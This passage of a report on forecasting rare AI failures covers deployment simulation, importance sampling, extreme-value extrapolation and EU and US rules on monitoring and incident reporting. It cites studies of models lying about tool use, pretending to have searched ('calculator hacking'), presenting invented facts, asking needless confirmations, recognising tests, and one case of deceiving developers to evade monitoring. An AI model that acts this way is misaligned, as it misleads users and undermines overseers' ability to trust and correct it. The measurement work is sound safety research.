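4. For each known kind, fix the instructions of an LLM judge and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast of prevalence.
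5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

A shop could do the same with its own past conversations before it moves its refund agent to a new model.

The last step makes the forecast checkable, which few safety tests are. But it only checks the forecast against the failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all cases in both the forecast and the result, the two can agree while both are too low.

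The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hate speech to lying about the results of a tool. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 in 100,000 messages, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

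The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. It was compared with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the tests could not predict a direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

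The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the most rigorous part of the study. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
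| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and a developer with this forecast would have known about the increase before release. The forecast was worst for calculator hacking, in the last row, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, while assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

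Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer on eight of those 11, compared with three of the nine that changed less. That is useful, though a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

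To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should reproduce the real rates apart from chance variation. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and has since fixed it.

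The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates on 21 April. The team therefore could not have fitted either set of forecasts to the results, but the revised set came after the release, too late to help decide on it.

The simulation's estimates were closer than those from the older tests on seven of nine behaviours in the first version (p = 0.13) and on eight in the second (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the team found mistakes in its inputs, and correcting them reduced the number to six (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmation.

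The automatic search for new misbehaviour has had only one real success. Run in hindsight on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assume that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

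### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and searched it for any mention of oversight.

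| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions such a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

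The near-perfect scores in the second column are less alarming than they look, because the copy had been told to look for tests and mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The third column is closer to the main concern, because the model raised the subject unprompted. But the 26.8% comes mainly from one of 15 sets of scheming tests, where the rate was 44%. The rate was 4% or less in 13 of the other 14.

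The simulated conversations seem almost indistinguishable from real ones, as expected, since people wrote the user messages. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. A new model would continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might learn to notice the difference.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return, so its work is harder to replay. If the shop replayed old conversations with the payment tool connected, the agent would issue the refunds again. If the shop disconnected the tool, the agent would behave as if the tool had failed.

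OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original task record, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A third model was then shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about what chance would give, when it had all of them.

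The judge of realism and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still detect the difference. The shop's case is easier because its agent uses a few simple tools, but harder because few shops have a complete record of what every tool returned.

### What outsiders can forecast

Only the provider has its users' conversations. The sample of 1.3 million conversations also left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and all traffic from companies that build products on OpenAI's models, so the published forecasts don't cover the shop's agent.

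Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outside auditors could use public data to predict how often misalignments occur in real use. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. They had newer OpenAI models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misalignment rates in the new replies with the real rates.

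The forecasts were rougher but still informative. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors were much larger than average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11.

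Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. Forecasting without it raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

WildChat is least useful for forecasting failures by agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. The size of that figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their 3.6-fold average, which covers the same six behaviours and two others. Even so, an auditor should not use old chats to forecast how the refund agent will handle payments.

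Public data allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Since Petri targets severe misbehaviour and WildChat consists of everyday chats, this agreement may mean that both measure general quality. GPT-5.4 could also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

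### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a run of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. If a run contains none, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 67,000 by the 3/n rule. A failure that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages would happen 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day.

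Larger runs can detect rarer failures, but the improvement is slow. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Each replay takes as much compute as a real reply, and a judge has to read it. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, researchers therefore need to learn more from each prompt than whether a single reply was good or bad.

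Forecasts can draw on the chance that a given prompt will produce a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks, to five small open models. For each request, they first recorded the answer a model gave when it always picked the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

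| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would look equally safe and almost perfect in a test with one answer per request. The figures in the last column may be too high, because a language model graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of being counted in that column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

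### Importance sampling

Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They draw the answers from a substitute, a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then weight each one to correct for this. If the substitute gives k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

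p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, p(x) is the probability that the real model would write answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the substitute would. The weights work because the substitute produces x with probability q(x), and q(x) × p(x)/q(x) is just p(x). On average, the sum therefore gives the real model's total probability of a harmful answer.

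Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the substitute gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful answer from the substitute then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers from the substitute, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. If the developer had taken 500 answers from the real model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

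In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, where the reduction was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of substitute. Suppose the real model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, but the substitute gives the second kind only once in a million tries. A sample of 500 will almost never include the second kind, so the estimate will usually be half the true value. If one does appear, it gets a weight of 50 and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The average over many samples is still right, but a developer who takes only one sample can't rely on that. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing, from a family of substitutes, the one that best matches the real model's harmful answers.

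The estimates could be checked only against 10,000 direct samples, in which an answer with a 1-in-10,000 chance would appear once on average. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 is therefore untested.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, as different users might. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but an estimate for one wording is still a poor guide to the risk when another user phrases the request differently.

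The method requires access to the model's weights, so a provider can use it but a business that rents the model can't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from small models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer also has to allow for prompts that no tester has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test. Their methods come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

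"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" first estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour. It converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. When these are plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high, the points often lie close to a straight line. The paper then extends the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

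The line implies a simple pattern. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, based on a test with 1,000 prompts, the factor is one half, so the number of zeros halves at each step:

| Riskiest prompt among | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
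| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tested these 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

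The riskiest prompt isn't the only danger, because many small risks add up. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of about 20-fold. A developer could use such a forecast to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in ten, but not to promise customers a particular rate.

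### Models that outsiders can only query

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Their method needs no access to a model's weights or probabilities. They tested it on replies that run far too long or repeat endlessly, which can be expensive for a company that pays by the word.

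For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they looked for replies of at least 6,000 tokens. They sent 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the replies had 492 tokens or more. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those replies, they searched for similar prompts that also passed 492 tokens, until they again had 1,000. A tenth of these passed 1,022 tokens. They repeated the procedure at that length and then at 2,243 tokens, where 23.3% of the final set reached 6,000. The estimated probability is the product of the steps:

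0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300.

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced a reply that long about once. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, nearly always because it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

These percentages come from artificial prompts, not ordinary use. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a mathematical procedure picks from a small model's vocabulary, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with a different small model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present the results as a comparison of models under the same conditions, not as estimates of prevalence. The shop could apply the same procedure to realistic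 customer messages, but it would first need a generator that produces them in the right proportions.

### When future use differs from the sample

All of these forecasts assume that future use will resemble the sample. Suppose the shop forecasts one error per 1,000 conversations from a year of selling clothes, and then starts to sell phones, which have different return rules. If the error rate for clothes stays at 0.1%, but phones account for 5% of conversations and the agent makes errors in 4% of those, the overall rate becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%, which is three times the forecast.

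OpenAI says new tools, world events and seasonal changes could all cause such a shift. In its own tests, changes in what users asked caused only modest errors, but the models tested, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, did similar jobs for similar users. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling the most recent conversations. This would help with gradual changes but not with a feature nobody has used yet.

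Extrapolation can fail even when test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a small test may contain no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would miss them all about 87% of the time, while 891 prompts in later use would include at least one about 94% of the time. When the test misses them, its ten riskiest prompts are all of ordinary kinds, and extending the line through those ten gives a forecast that is too low.

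They found the same problem with prompts that real people had written. Using WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. However, a model can become predictable by failing more often. In a version without safeguards, where the model had to keep a password secret, the forecast improved while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore allow only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

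With this rule, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in the password task and 14 in a game where an agent had to avoid traps, so the errors themselves became roughly eight and four times smaller. In the trap game, ordinary training to play better improved the forecast just as much. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

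The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had eight billion parameters, and the new test prompts were of the same kinds as the training prompts. The method also trains a model on the score that evaluators later use to judge it, so the score could improve while the behaviour does not. They checked for this in the password task by reading longer replies, in case the model had only learned to reveal the password later. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model in none.

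Like the 3/n rule, these forecasts don't cover attackers. Importance sampling can estimate how often a prompt found by red teaming succeeds, but how often attackers will send it depends on what they stand to gain.

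## What laws and standards require

Almost no law sets a maximum failure rate for AI systems. Most require organisations to choose their own tests and limits, keep records and report the most serious failures. The rules depend on what the system does, so they differ for a bank's credit model, a hospital's sepsis alert and a shop's refund agent. The company that developed the refund agent's language model has other legal duties.

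### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a part of one that protects people's safety, and the product needs an outside assessment. The credit model comes under Annex III, and the sepsis alert would usually come under Annex I as a medical device.

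The refund agent would normally come under neither. The European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that the Act's definitions cover AI agents, but the high-risk duties apply to an agent only if its use is high-risk. The Act therefore doesn't require the shop to monitor its agent. A chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, and consumer law still applies when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that no duties would apply to 85% of AI systems.

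### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted on 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of 6 December 2026, the duties on risk management, logs, robustness and monitoring by deployers are not yet in force.

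The start date is less clear for Article 72, on monitoring after release, and Article 73, on serious incidents. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so their start date is still 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, says they have applied to AI in many Annex I products since that date.

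Two other provisions support the opposite reading. The rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and Article 111 exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Together, they seem to mean that Articles 72 and 73 bind almost no one before December 2027. That looks like the better reading, but a provider whose system had contributed to a death would be unwise to rely on it.

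The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change old systems. If a company starts selling a credit model in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model after the deadline without new duties. If it significantly changes the design, all the high-risk duties apply at once. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as such a change, so a provider that detects drift might hesitate to correct it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

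### What providers of high-risk systems will have to do

Article 9 of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but in practice it will usually be the provider. The provider must also take account of what monitoring reveals after release, which makes a correction loop compulsory.

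The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It therefore can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but the Act doesn't set one. The provider of a credit model could set a limit of 1% or 0.1% on serious errors. By the 3/n rule, about 300 test cases with no serious errors would support the first limit, and about 3,000 would support the second. Either limit would comply if it was "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an authority that disagreed would have to argue about what that phrase means.

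Comparing a safeguard's cost with the loss it prevents would give "acceptable" a more precise meaning. Suppose a safeguard costs €100,000 a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a €10 million loss. It prevents an expected loss of €200,000 a year, so the provider should install it. This method works less well for fundamental rights, because there is no agreed price for a discriminatory refusal.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the deployer can compare it with its own results. The system must also withstand faults and attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against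 disruptions to performance and identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Commission only has to encourage the development of ways to measure robustness, so a provider can't look up how much is enough.

Article 15 also covers self-reinforcing loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. It would apply to a credit model that updates itself from its own lending records. It would probably not apply to a hospital model with fixed settings, even though that model's alerts can change patients' outcomes and so distort the hospital's records just as badly.

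Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market.

### What deployers will have to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, so poor instructions could lead to poor monitoring. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use of the system.

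The AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a credit model, because the bank would delete its logs before it knew which borrowers had defaulted, so the period should be well over a year. Banks keep these logs under financial services law, and following that law's rules on internal governance also fulfils their monitoring duty under the AI Act.

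### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider that only waited for complaints would not comply. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The article sets no sample size, frequency or alarm threshold.

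The provider writes its own monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original text, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 72*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The amendment removed the Commission's power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The amendment's stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation.

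The template may arrive only 13 weeks before the duties start for credit models. That is probably too little time to set up data sharing with dozens of banks, so providers will have to start setting it up before they have the template.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident, under the AI Act, is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
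- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that a link between the incident and the AI system is reasonably likely. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

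The reporting deadline runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but it is not entirely clear when the deployer's awareness counts. A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider. The quoted phrase may apply only when the deployer has to report. If it applies more widely, a deployer that waited 12 days before telling the provider would leave the provider only three days to report. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring prompt notice in its contracts.

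After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers who want to roll a system back quickly should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty version first. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

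For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a faulty sepsis alert contributed to a patient's death, the manufacturer would report the death under medical-device law.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's vagueness about which incidents are serious. For example, a single loan refusal based on ethnicity could breach a law that protects fundamental rights, but the provider might not see an incident until it found a pattern of such refusals. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but released a draft for comment on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

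### Who can impose fines

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the main ceiling on fines as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. This ceiling applies to breaches of the duties on risk management, logs and robustness, and of deployers' duties. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, although a provider with no monitoring system at all would also breach a quality-management duty that it does cover. The fine for a late incident report may therefore depend on national law.

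The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the developer of a language model sold its own hiring tool, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office can apply the 3% ceiling to a breach of any applicable provision, so a late report could cost such a company more than it would cost a competitor under national supervision. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day.

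### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 explicitly requires worst-case testing of these models. Providers must evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

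The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission says it still prefers to discuss problems with providers first, and may use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

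Most relevant providers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the EU AI Act. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards required at each level. Before releasing a model, the signatory carries out a full risk assessment, and the code lists red teaming as one possible method.

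After release, signatories run shorter tests at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain date or a change in who can use the model. They also monitor the model in use and examine serious incidents. If any of these reveals a problem, they have to test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment. They review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The code specifies these procedures in detail, but each company proposes and justifies its own limit on risk.

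The code also gives "without undue delay" a definite meaning. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two shortest deadlines, for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity:

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
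| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories to the code send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrections. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it also covers related patterns found in monitoring, including near misses. A provider can supply this information only if it kept suitable records before the incident. According to the code, the information is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone looks for it.

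The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents doesn't help providers of general-purpose models, because it excludes those models (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

### United States: federal agencies and frontier developers

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The main rules for the federal government's own use of AI are in memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. The memo binds federal agencies but does not cover national security systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

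An agency must test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor performance and harmful effects, train its staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. If a vendor won't give the agency access to a model, the agency can test the model by sending it queries and examining the answers. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memo sets no fines and no fixed deadline for reporting incidents.

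California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, which limits they use and how they respond to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years.

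Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Even if no one is injured, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so California would learn of some near misses that the EU's Article 73 doesn't cover.

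The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a ceiling of at least 3% in the EU. However, SB 53 penalises developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, which makes their promises about testing enforceable.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

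In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws. Congress could override them by statute, but had not done so by the autumn of 2026.

### Banks and medical devices

Banks and hospitals also have sector rules, some much older. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, advised banks to review every model at least once a year, test it with extreme inputs to find where it becomes unreliable, and document it well enough for an outsider to understand how it works. Its 2026 replacement takes a more risk-based approach and excludes generative and agentic AI.

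Both texts are supervisory guidance and set no fines or incident-reporting deadlines. US regulators can't penalise a bank just for departing from guidance, but they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change, which would discourage retraining. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan has three parts:

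1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on data from new hospitals.
2. The method for making and testing each change, including the results it has to achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another review. Suppose the plan for a sepsis model requires it to catch at least 80% of cases on a new test set, with no more than three false alerts for each correct one. A retrained version that catches 83% and stays within the false-alert limit can go into use, but one that catches 78% can't. A plan isn't compulsory, and a change outside it may need a new application.

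Device manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death linked to a device. The FDA can seek recalls, seizures and civil penalties. These rules are in force, but they cover the sepsis alert only if the FDA treats it as a device. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt.

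### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends monitoring systems in use, checking that they fail safely, and planning how to respond to incidents and switch systems off. A 2024 supplement on generative AI also recommends red teaming. Each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, and nobody certifies compliance with the framework.

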